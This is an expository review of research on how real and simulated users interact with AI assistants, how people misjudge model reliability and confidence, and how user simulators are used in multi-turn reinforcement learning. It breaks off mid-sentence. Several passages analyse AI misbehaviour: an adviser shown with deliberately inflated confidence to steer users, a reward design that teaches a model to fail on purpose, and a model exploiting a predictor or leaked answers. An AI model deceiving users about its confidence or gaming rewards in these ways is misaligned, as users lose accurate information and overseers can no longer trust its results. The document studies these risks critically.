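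The participants were also playing a part. Their goals came from a script, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted, and they lost nothing if the agent booked the wrong flight. Some may have written short messages because they were paid and wanted to finish, while others may have been more patient than a customer with a flight to catch. The researchers also had GPT-5 check how well each person had played the role, and removed conversations that fell short. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. This filter could remove some of the odd behaviour that makes people hard to simulate.

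### What a pass or fail leaves out

Participants also reported whether the agent had completed their task, and they were about as likely to report success when the agent had failed the program's test as when it had passed. They judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Part of the explanation is that the program requires an exact match with the expected database, so an agent that solves the customer's problem in another valid way fails. A pass also doesn't always mean that the customer got what they wanted. Sometimes the company's rules forbid the request, and the right response is to refuse and explain why. When participants reported that this had happened, the agent passed 81% of the time. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same for passed and failed conversations.

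But participants' ratings can be wrong too. Participants couldn't see the database, so they might not notice that the agent had changed the wrong order, and they might be delighted with a refund that the rules forbid. They also rated the agent straight after the conversation, before they could see any consequences, as the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study first did. Later audits also found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and in its pass/fail scoring. These faults could explain some of the disagreement and make the exact success rates less reliable. They matter less for the comparison between people and simulators, because both worked on the same tasks.

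Language models did not reproduce people's ratings. On average, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness above people's ratings by 55% of the scale, and the agent's overall performance by 18%. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's. Overrating every conversation by the same amount would not harm training on comparisons, but the average errors don't show whether GPT-5.1 and a person would choose the same conversation from a pair.

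### Medical advice

A customer service agent has most of the facts in its database, but a medical chatbot depends much more on what the person tells it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized experiment with 1,298 people in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday situations, covering conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose one of five courses of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Their answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

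The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
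| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at identifying conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model.

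The models named a relevant medical condition less often in conversation with people than when given the whole scenario. GPT-4o's rate fell from 94.7% to 65.7%, Llama 3's from 99.2% to 67.0%, and Command R+'s from 90.8% to 73.2%. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked.

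The second loss, between the conversation and the participant's final answer, was at least as large. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations on average, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. When a model suggested a correct condition, it often suggested a wrong one too, without making clear which was more likely.

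Small differences in wording could greatly change a model's advice. Two participants given the scenario about bleeding around the brain described their symptoms in very similar messages. One response recommended emergency care, while the other told the person to lie down in a dark room. In two of the 30 conversations, the model focused on an unimportant detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia.

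Participants also approached the conversation in ways a designer might not expect. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could usefully reply. One seems to have deliberately held back information to test the model's suggestions against it later. Not all of this did harm, and some participants noticed a mistake and redirected the conversation.

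Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than people on both questions, and their answers varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. People with the same model and scenario gave both right and wrong answers.

The simulations were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than another at choosing a course of action, real people scored between two and 3.3 points higher, depending on the model, rather than the ten that perfect prediction would give. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real scores. Medical licensing exam questions were little help in predicting people's results either. A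 model could score above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

The loss was much larger with real patients, but some of it came from having to pass the information through a conversation. Even the simulated patients, who were cooperative, reached only 60.7%, well below the models' 94.9%.

The data date from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. A newer model might help people more by asking better questions or stating more clearly which diagnosis is most likely, but Bean and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume this from its exam scores. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a frightening headache might describe it more fully than a person reading about one, or might be too distressed to describe it well.

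### When people help more than the simulator

Real users don't always make a model's task harder. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models in five interactive settings, then tested the best two models with real users in two guessing games. In one, the model asks questions to work out what the user is thinking of, and in the other it must uncover the hidden explanation behind a strange story.

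The smaller model guessed what the user was thinking of in 61% of games when GPT-4o played the user, and the larger model did so in 56%. Both succeeded in 78% of games with people. The test has only 41 such games, so the gains are seven and nine extra wins. The smaller model's average score in the story game rose from 0.18 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is a full explanation.

Judging by the conversations, the reason seems to be that GPT-4o was instructed to answer questions only with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while the human players also dropped hints, for example that an event was in the past "but not that far". The players knew they mustn't reveal the answer, but they treated the game as something to solve together.

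The five players were unpaid volunteers, all doctoral students in computer science. They probably knew better than most people what would help a language model, and they may have wanted it to do well. Qian and colleagues call the test preliminary and say that other participants might behave differently. The result also depends on the simulator's strict rules. In τ-bench, the simulated customers were free to offer information unprompted, and did so more readily than people. A simulator can therefore be too helpful or not helpful enough, depending on its instructions and the task.

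### People with their own work to do

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers used coding agents on their own projects rather than playing a role. The developers had installed a tool that records these sessions and had published the recordings along with their code.

In the studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They also interrupted the agent while it was working in about 4.5% of turns. Together, pushback and interruptions affected 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

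These figures don't mean that half of the agents' work was bad. A language model that rated the sessions for success gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100, and 59.4% of all the code the agents wrote ended up in what users saved to their projects. The most common type of user kept the same goal throughout but corrected the details meticulously, which people can do while being fairly happy with the overall result. Some corrections also concern preferences that the user didn't think to mention until the agent had done something else.

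We also can't tell from the 3% how often an agent should have asked. A coding agent can answer many questions by reading the project's files, and a developer would soon tire of an assistant that asked about everything. But corrections are about 15 times as common as clarifying questions, so asking more questions would probably have prevented some corrections. A benchmark that gives complete instructions at the start can't measure this, because the agent has nothing to ask about.

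The developers in *SWE-chat* chose to make their sessions public and adopted the recording tool early, so they may be more expert or more demanding than most. Baumann and colleagues also used language models to label pushback, choosing the best after comparing several with human labels. Still, they found almost the same rate of pushback whether the agent wrote nearly all of the code or the user wrote it all.

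### Failures that nobody mentions

Developers can run a program and see that it doesn't work, but someone who asks a chatbot about history or for help with a letter may never discover a mistake. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) looked for such cases in 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had received free access in return for letting their conversations be published.

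The language model Claude Opus 4.6 classified 62,557 of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong, so a company that looked only for complaints would have missed most of the problems. In 12% the failure was visible, for instance because the user complained or corrected the answer, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

The 79% is hard to interpret because 63% of all the conversations had only one user message, and a person who never writes again can't complain about the answer. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of the failures were invisible, which is a better estimate of how often people stay silent about a failure when they keep talking to the model.

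It is also hard to tell a silent failure from a silent success. The most common label, "the walkaway", describes a conversation that ends abruptly and without explanation, but some people leave because they have what they need, and nobody asked the users which it was. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on failures 94% of the time, but both were using the same summary of signals in the conversation, such as an expression of frustration. When they read the conversations themselves, they agreed 86% of the time.

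The models in these conversations, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, are far behind current ones. To test whether the pattern persists, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 of the single-message conversations and had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, write new answers. Failures were much less common, but the great majority of those that remained were still invisible. The second result was almost inevitable, because no user was there to react to the new answers. The test is good evidence that newer models fail less often on the same requests, but it can't show whether people have become better at noticing failures.

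Two other common kinds of invisible failure are harder to explain as satisfied customers leaving. In "the silent mismatch", the model answers a different question from the one the user meant, but the answer is plausible enough that the conversation continues. In "the confidence trap", the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. The answer often contains precise details and real-sounding sources, so the user has little reason to object.

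## Why do people misjudge what a model will do?

People decide whether to check a model's answer partly based on what they have already seen it do. A customer who has watched an airline's AI assistant sort out a trip with three connections probably won't double-check when it moves a single flight. That trust is less justified with a language model than with a human agent, who can usually do an easier task if they can do a hard one of the same kind.

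### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this kind of inference the human generalization function. Let b(x) be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that a model will answer question x correctly. The function is the rule that updates this belief to b(x | x′) after the person sees the model's answer to another question, x′. In an everyday example from MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, you might expect a friend who is fussy about grammar to be good at constructing sentences too, even though you've never asked them about it.

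Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples through Prolific. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and covered subjects such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would lead to revisions, and concentrated the survey on those.

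BERT learned to predict people's reactions fairly well. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 given ten examples. So people generalize in fairly consistent ways. BERT also predicted that people would be more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%).

These habits can make a more capable model worse to use. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. If the same user concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

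To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models. Their score is the average of

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

divided by its highest possible value. Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how much the wrong answers count. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least α / (1 + α) sure of it, so α = 1 means 50% sure and α = 99 means 99% sure. These are the results for four of the models:

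| Model | User needs 50% | User needs 90% | User needs 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of eight models when mistakes carried little weight and worst when they carried the most (α = 99). But at α = 99, the top and bottom models differed by only 0.013, estimated from 500 pairs of questions. The score there mostly measures how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. It implies that people gave those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, both for GPT-4 and for the much weaker Alpaca. It is safer to conclude only that GPT-4's greater ability did not help people foresee its failures.

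Respondents saw only one answer from an unnamed model, so regular users may do better. In a small follow-up with chemistry and logic questions, people's confidence tracked other people's accuracy more closely than it tracked the accuracy of language models.

### Easy for people, hard for models

All eight of those models are now old, and newer research mostly studies models' failures and people's expectations separately. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compares models with five French speakers on trivia questions labelled beginner, confirmed or expert. On the topics the models found hardest, the people's scores fell gradually as the questions got harder, while the models scored close to chance even on beginner questions. The researchers suggest that difficulty for a model may depend on how much its training data contain about the topic, which a user can't see. *Capturing Humans' Mental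 Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

The strongest models still fail at some easy tasks, though less often. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to collect such failures in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 prompts that people find simple and chose them partly because a failure would be surprising. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on repeated tries and close variants. Someone who sees one success and expects another will usually be right, but one success is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The researchers did not ask users what they expected the models to do.

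The gap is far larger on some visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting separate regions in an image, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%. The failures follow patterns, though. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a method that uses an "ability profile" of a model to forecast its results on unfamiliar tasks. Users don't have such a profile in mind when they decide what to delegate.

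### Expectations that persist

People can correct their expectations of a model as they use it, but they may not correct them enough. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to fix its accuracy on each task. Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was ten points higher after one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Within a task, participants adjusted their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%, a typical participant would have lowered it only to about 70%.

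Some carry-over is reasonable, since skill at grammar may indicate the quality of the whole system. But participants relied on the assistant according to how accurate they believed it was, so a mistaken belief could keep affecting their decisions after several bad answers.

Experience with AI may not help much. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that experienced users predicted an AI's choices no more accurately than less experienced ones. People expected the AI to choose as humans would, and as they themselves would. In the paper's theoretical model, improving an AI's alignment can even harm people who see it as humanlike, because they change what they delegate to it in the wrong way.

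### How wording changes confidence

People also judge each answer by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in an answer with the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to that answer being right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia. Across the two main experiments, a total of 301 participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not its probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

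The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right. Discrimination is how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance level.

| Measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanation | People, wording matched to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
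| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 69% |

With ordinary explanations, people were too confident and barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overconfidence. The researchers included unusually many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-4o got 63% right, compared with 85% in a broader sample. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' own probabilities were a much better guide on the same questions.

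In the second experiment, each explanation began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each step up raised people's confidence, with a Bayes factor above 100, which means the data were over 100 times more likely if the wording mattered than if it didn't. Across the three models, people also trusted long explanations more than short ones (Bayes factor 25), and short ones more than bare statements of the answer and how sure the model was (above 100). GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while its bare statements had about nine. The extra words didn't help people spot mistakes, as discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements.

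The last column of the table covers only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was a calibration error of 0.203 and discrimination of 65%, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

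Participants in the multiple-choice experiments did not answer better when they were better at judging how confident to be, though. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They knew when to be doubtful but didn't know the right answer, which they could have looked up outside an experiment.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may cause some of the overconfidence, because raters prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has committed to an answer may also go on to produce text that supports it. The experiments don't test either explanation. How much it helps to match a model's words to its confidence also depends on how accurate that confidence is. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident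 on the easiest ones.

### Should the stated confidence suit the user?

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence figure may lead to poor decisions if people give it too much or too little weight. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried adjusting the figure to suit how people use it. Participants answered questions with two options, such as which of two cities a photo showed, by moving a slider towards the option they favoured. They then saw the advice as a mark on the slider and could change their answer. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, standing in for an AI.

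People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to advice and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the values of α and β that would produce the best final answers in

shown confidence = sigmoid(α × A + β)

where A is ln(p / (1 − p)) and p is the original confidence in the recommended option. With α = 1 and β = 0, the figure stays the same. Raising either number makes the advice look surer without changing which option it recommends.

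Suppose, with invented numbers, that α and β are both 1. Advice with 70% confidence has A = 0.85, so the person sees sigmoid(1.85), or 86%. Suppose also that people switch only when the confidence shown with the advice is more than ten points above their own. Someone who is 65% sure that a photo shows Chicago would ignore a suggestion of San Francisco shown with 70% confidence, but would follow it at 86%. If the advice is right in 70 of 100 such disagreements, showing 86% instead of 70% raises the number of correct final answers from 30 to 70.

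The real gains were smaller. In a test with new participants in the UK, the altered figures raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for dating paintings, 1.7 for recognizing cities and 5.2 overall. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant when the UK and US results were combined (p = 0.009).

The 86% figure is false, and Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users. They don't recommend it for practical use. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they had no chance to notice that the figure was false. People who used such an adviser for months might learn to discount its figures, and would then have no reliable way to tell when its actual confidence was high.

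The method also depends on an accurate model of the person. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer, and the advice is right in only 40 of 100 disagreements with people like them. They would ignore the advice if its stated confidence were 70% but follow it at 86%. Raising the figure to 86% would therefore reduce the number of correct answers from 60 to 40. In the painting task, the advice was about 90% accurate and people alone were about 64% accurate, so encouraging them to follow it usually helped. Steyvers and colleagues' participants already trusted the models too much, and inflated confidence figures would probably have made that worse.

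Language models don't yet seem to predict users' expectations well enough for this kind of tailoring. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026), the strongest model predicted only about 40% of what users expected from an answer, even when allowed many more guesses than the 2.91 expectations the average user expressed. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports that people expect different responses from an AI than from another person, but models' assumptions about users fit conversations between people. For example, the models assumed that users were looking for validation.

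### Training a model to be predictable

Vafa, Steyvers, Vodrahalli and their colleagues measured people's expectations or tried to change them. They did not train a language model to be easier to predict, so conclusions about training are inferences from their results.

A reward for a single answer doesn't depend on what the user expected. Imagine two models that each get 80 of 100 questions right. One fails on the 20 that look hardest to people, and the other's failures are spread evenly across easy-looking and hard-looking questions. Both get the same average reward for correctness. But a user who asks only the 80 easiest-looking questions gets 80 right answers from the first model and 64 from the second. Training doesn't directly favour the first model. It may still help indirectly, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes that could surprise people, and a rubric can reward a model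 for admitting doubt.

A developer could penalize surprise directly by asking users beforehand how likely the model is to succeed, then subtracting a penalty such as λ × (b − y)² from the model's reward, where b is the user's estimate and y is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. But this can teach the model to fail on purpose. If a user gives the model a 10% chance, the penalty is 0.81λ for a right answer and only 0.01λ for a wrong one. With a reward of 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong, the wrong answer scores higher whenever λ is above 1.25.

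Penalising only misplaced trust, with λ × b × (1 − y), avoids this because right answers then carry no penalty. Someone still has to supply b for every question. A predictor like BERT could estimate it in place of users, but the model could learn to exploit the predictor's errors, as it does with a reward model, and the predictor would need new data as people learned what the model could do.

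## Can simulated users prepare a model for real ones?

A model needs a huge number of conversations to practise on people's reactions, and few people would volunteer to talk to a half-trained assistant thousands of times. A language model can play the user instead. It costs little to run and is always available, but language models playing customers tend to be wordier, politer and more forthcoming than real ones. An assistant trained with them might therefore become very good at serving customers unlike the ones it will actually meet.

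### How the practice works

The usual method is multi-turn reinforcement learning. For the airline's assistant, it would go like this:

1. The developer gives the user simulator a hidden goal, such as moving a flight to Friday afternoon. The assistant doesn't see the goal.
2. The simulator and the assistant take turns writing messages until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a limit, such as five exchanges.
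3. A judge that knows the goal scores the whole conversation.
4. The assistant goes through several conversations from the same starting point, and an algorithm makes the replies in the better ones more likely.

A common algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives every reply in a conversation the same credit:

credit = (reward for this conversation − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

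Suppose four conversations about the Friday flight score 9, 7, 7 and 5. The average is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the credits are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Perhaps the assistant listed both flights at the start of the best conversation but offered only the 7 a.m. flight at the start of the worst, so the customer gave up. Training then favours the first opening over the second because of what happened later in each conversation.

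After each update, the new version of the assistant produces the next conversations. Researchers call these conversations on-policy data because they come from the same version of the model that is being trained. They let the assistant practise recovering from its latest mistakes, as the learner does in DAgger, but the simulator determines what follows each mistake.

CollabLLM (2025), by Shirley Wu and colleagues, is an early example of training for later turns. It rewards replies for how they affect the rest of the conversation, with a language model playing the user. The model is instructed to act like a lazy, fallible person who makes vague requests at first, misspells words and sometimes gives wrong information. An ordinary assistant model told to act as a user is called a role-played simulator. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), by Li, Jin and colleagues, extends the idea beyond chat to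 AI agents that do research alongside human scientists.

### Changing only the simulator

For *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, against different simulators. They kept the starting model, the scoring rubric and the two AI judges the same, and built all four main simulators from one larger Qwen model:

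- a role-played simulator that used CollabLLM's instructions and made up the whole user side;
- a role-played simulator that started from a real person's opening message;
- a role-played simulator that also received a random persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers;
- a fine-tuned simulator, which started from a real opening message and had learned to continue as users do in recorded conversations.

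The recordings came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models. Another model summarized what each user wanted. The researchers then trained the simulator on about 269,000 conversations to predict the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to predict when the user would end the conversation.

They tested the results on 283 people, who each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants. Participants chose their topic from a list. For at least five turns, they picked the better of two replies, and the conversation continued from there.

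| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

"Untrained" here means without the extra training, as the starting model was already a working assistant. On the measure used in training, the assistant's average score with the role-played simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people comparing it with the starting model had no clear preference.

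The fine-tuned simulator had a modest advantage. Participants often described the assistant trained with it as more personal and attentive to context, but some found its replies too long or too literary, especially when they wanted something short.

The study also doesn't show how much of the advantage came from fine-tuning. People tested only the first of the three role-played versions, which invented its opening messages, while the fine-tuned simulator started from real ones. An automatic test, WildBench, helps to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of real opening messages. It contains 1,024 conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant writes the next reply in each, and AI judges check it against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

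| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-played, invented opening | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played, real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-played, real opening and persona | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned, real opening | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings raised the share of requirements met by three percentage points. Personas added about one more point, too little to distinguish from chance when the two assistants were compared directly. Fine-tuning the simulator added nearly four points to the best role-played result. The real openings may therefore explain some of the preference people showed, but probably not all of it. WildBench may slightly favor the fine-tuned simulator because the benchmark's conversations come from the same source as the simulator's training data.

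The benefit depended on the kind of task. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing, and 10.2 more in editing, than the one trained on invented openings. There was no clear difference in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those areas depends mostly on solving the problem, and less on working out what the user wants.

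A larger model didn't make role-play more useful. When the simulator used a newer model of 14 or 32 billion parameters, the share of requirements met was 57.5% and 59.2%, not significantly different from the original 57.7%. With fine-tuned simulators, the share rose from 60.7% at 7 billion parameters to 61.5% at 14 billion and 64.8% at 32 billion. The researchers' explanation is that a stronger model told to act as a user writes more fluently, but not more like a person. Fine-tuning gives a larger model human behavior to learn from, and the larger fine-tuned models did predict recorded users' messages better.

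### Unfamiliar simulators

People are expensive to recruit, so researchers often test a trained assistant with simulators it hasn't met. Suh and colleagues did this too, adding a second fine-tuned simulator that had learned from later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer models. These are average scores out of 100:

| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-played user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
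|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played, invented opening | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants did equally well with the role-played user, but the one trained on role-play was about ten points behind with either fine-tuned user. Another assistant, trained on role-play with real openings, fell further behind as conversations with the fine-tuned user got longer, as one would expect if errors about people build up. With the role-played user it was trained with, the gap stayed about the same.

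In the middle column, the assistant trained on role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one with both fine-tuned users, although people had no preference between the two. The simulated tests put the assistants in roughly the right order but exaggerated this one's improvement. One possible reason is that the judges used in training also scored these tests, so the assistant may have learned what they rate highly. The tasks also differed, since the human study covered only writing.

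### When practice makes an assistant worse

An unrealistic simulator can also do harm. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on two tasks. In the first, it helps a user edit a document and is scored with BLEU, which measures how closely the final text matches the wording of a target text. In the second, it tutors a simulated pupil in mathematics and is scored on the share of conversations that reach the right answer.

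| Training | Editing score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| CollabLLM's method, repeated with this model | 33.1 | 82.3% |
| Fixed conversation histories | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Role-played simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| "Calibrated" simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the role-played simulator made the assistant worse at editing than before. It also wrote more, averaging about 4,000 tokens instead of 2,500. Wang and colleagues blame the simulator for accepting bad work and giving away parts of the answer. The reward depended on how closely the final document matched the target, so leaked text could raise it directly but praise could not. An assistant that came to rely on leaks would do badly with a user who gave less away, though the scores alone don't show whether this happened. In mathematics, practice with the same kind of simulator seemed to help.

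The calibrated simulator repaired the damage. It is a smaller Qwen model that learned to imitate Qwen3-235B, a language model that played the user in nearly 18,000 conversations. The paper nevertheless describes the simulator as trained on real human interactions. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final test, so the simulator had learned to behave like the same user the assistant would face.

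This supports the theory in one respect, because the assistant did better when the reactions in training resembled those in the test. It doesn't show that the simulator resembled people. The other differences in the table are less certain than the fall in editing. With the role-played simulator, for instance, mathematics accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over three runs, which is larger than the 2.2-point improvement from calibration.

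### More difficult customers

If default simulators are too pleasant, developers can write instructions for an impatient or suspicious customer by hand, but these may produce a caricature. Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, instead had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates personas. For each version of the program, a classifier estimated how human the simulated customers looked, based on 19 features such as message length and politeness. A second score measured how well a group of personas covered the range of behaviour in recorded human conversations, so a program that produced only copies of one convincing customer would score poorly.

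The program began with general traits like terseness and ended with specific instructions, such as to leave the order number out of the first message or answer only one question at a time. In one set of shopping tasks, messages averaged 9.2 words from people, 54.6 from the default simulator and 11.4 from the new simulator. Sixteen people read conversations without knowing who had written the customer's side. They judged the customer human 80.4% of the time with the new personas, 80.0% with real people and 46.5% with the default simulator.

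To test whether the new personas help an agent, Chopra and colleagues trained two copies of a customer-service agent to imitate successful conversations, without reinforcement learning. One copy learned only from conversations with the default simulator, and the other learned from a mixture that included conversations with the new personas. In a live test, 36 people had 239 conversations with the two agents.

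| Measure | Default simulator only | With new personas |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per conversation | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The abstract reports the first difference as a 23% improvement, but that is relative to 29.5%, so the difference is about seven percentage points. If the conversations were split roughly evenly, chance could easily produce a difference that size. The researchers' analysis by task is more favourable, with the odds of success about twice as high for the second agent. But the participants weren't reacting entirely on their own, because a language model showed them cards suggesting what to say next and how to behave. The cards were meant to keep them close to the test's scenarios, though participants could ignore them.

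### What users were thinking

A recorded conversation shows what a person wrote but usually not why they wrote it. Yet a customer's reason for refusing a 7 a.m. flight, for example, affects what they write next. Phan and colleagues tried to teach their simulator, MIMESIS, some of these reasons.

MIMESIS first learned to predict users' messages in recorded conversations. It then trained on ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which users reported why they had sent a message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. From these reports, it learned to write a thought, hidden from the assistant, before each message.

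The researchers also used ThoughtTrace to identify 13 realistic behaviours that make users harder to help. They include judging an answer by criteria the user hasn't mentioned, gradually changing the requirements, and not cooperating when asked to clarify. The researchers trained MIMESIS to simulate these behaviours in customer-service scenarios. Its reward depended on whether the behaviour appeared, came at a suitable moment, sounded natural and fitted the facts of the scenario. It lost points if it announced "I am changing my requirements" instead of changing them.

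Phan and colleagues then kept the 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS fixed and trained agents against it with multi-turn reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained other agents the same way with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 playing the user. They tested both groups of agents with nine unfamiliar users in eight environments, three of which were not used in training. The agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine users, and their average score rose from 26.10 to 29.54.

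The simulator's private thoughts provided a further gain. After a conversation, a separate coaching model reads each reply along with the simulated user's thought and next message, and writes a note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent then rates each token of the original reply with the note in view. The training weight for a token is
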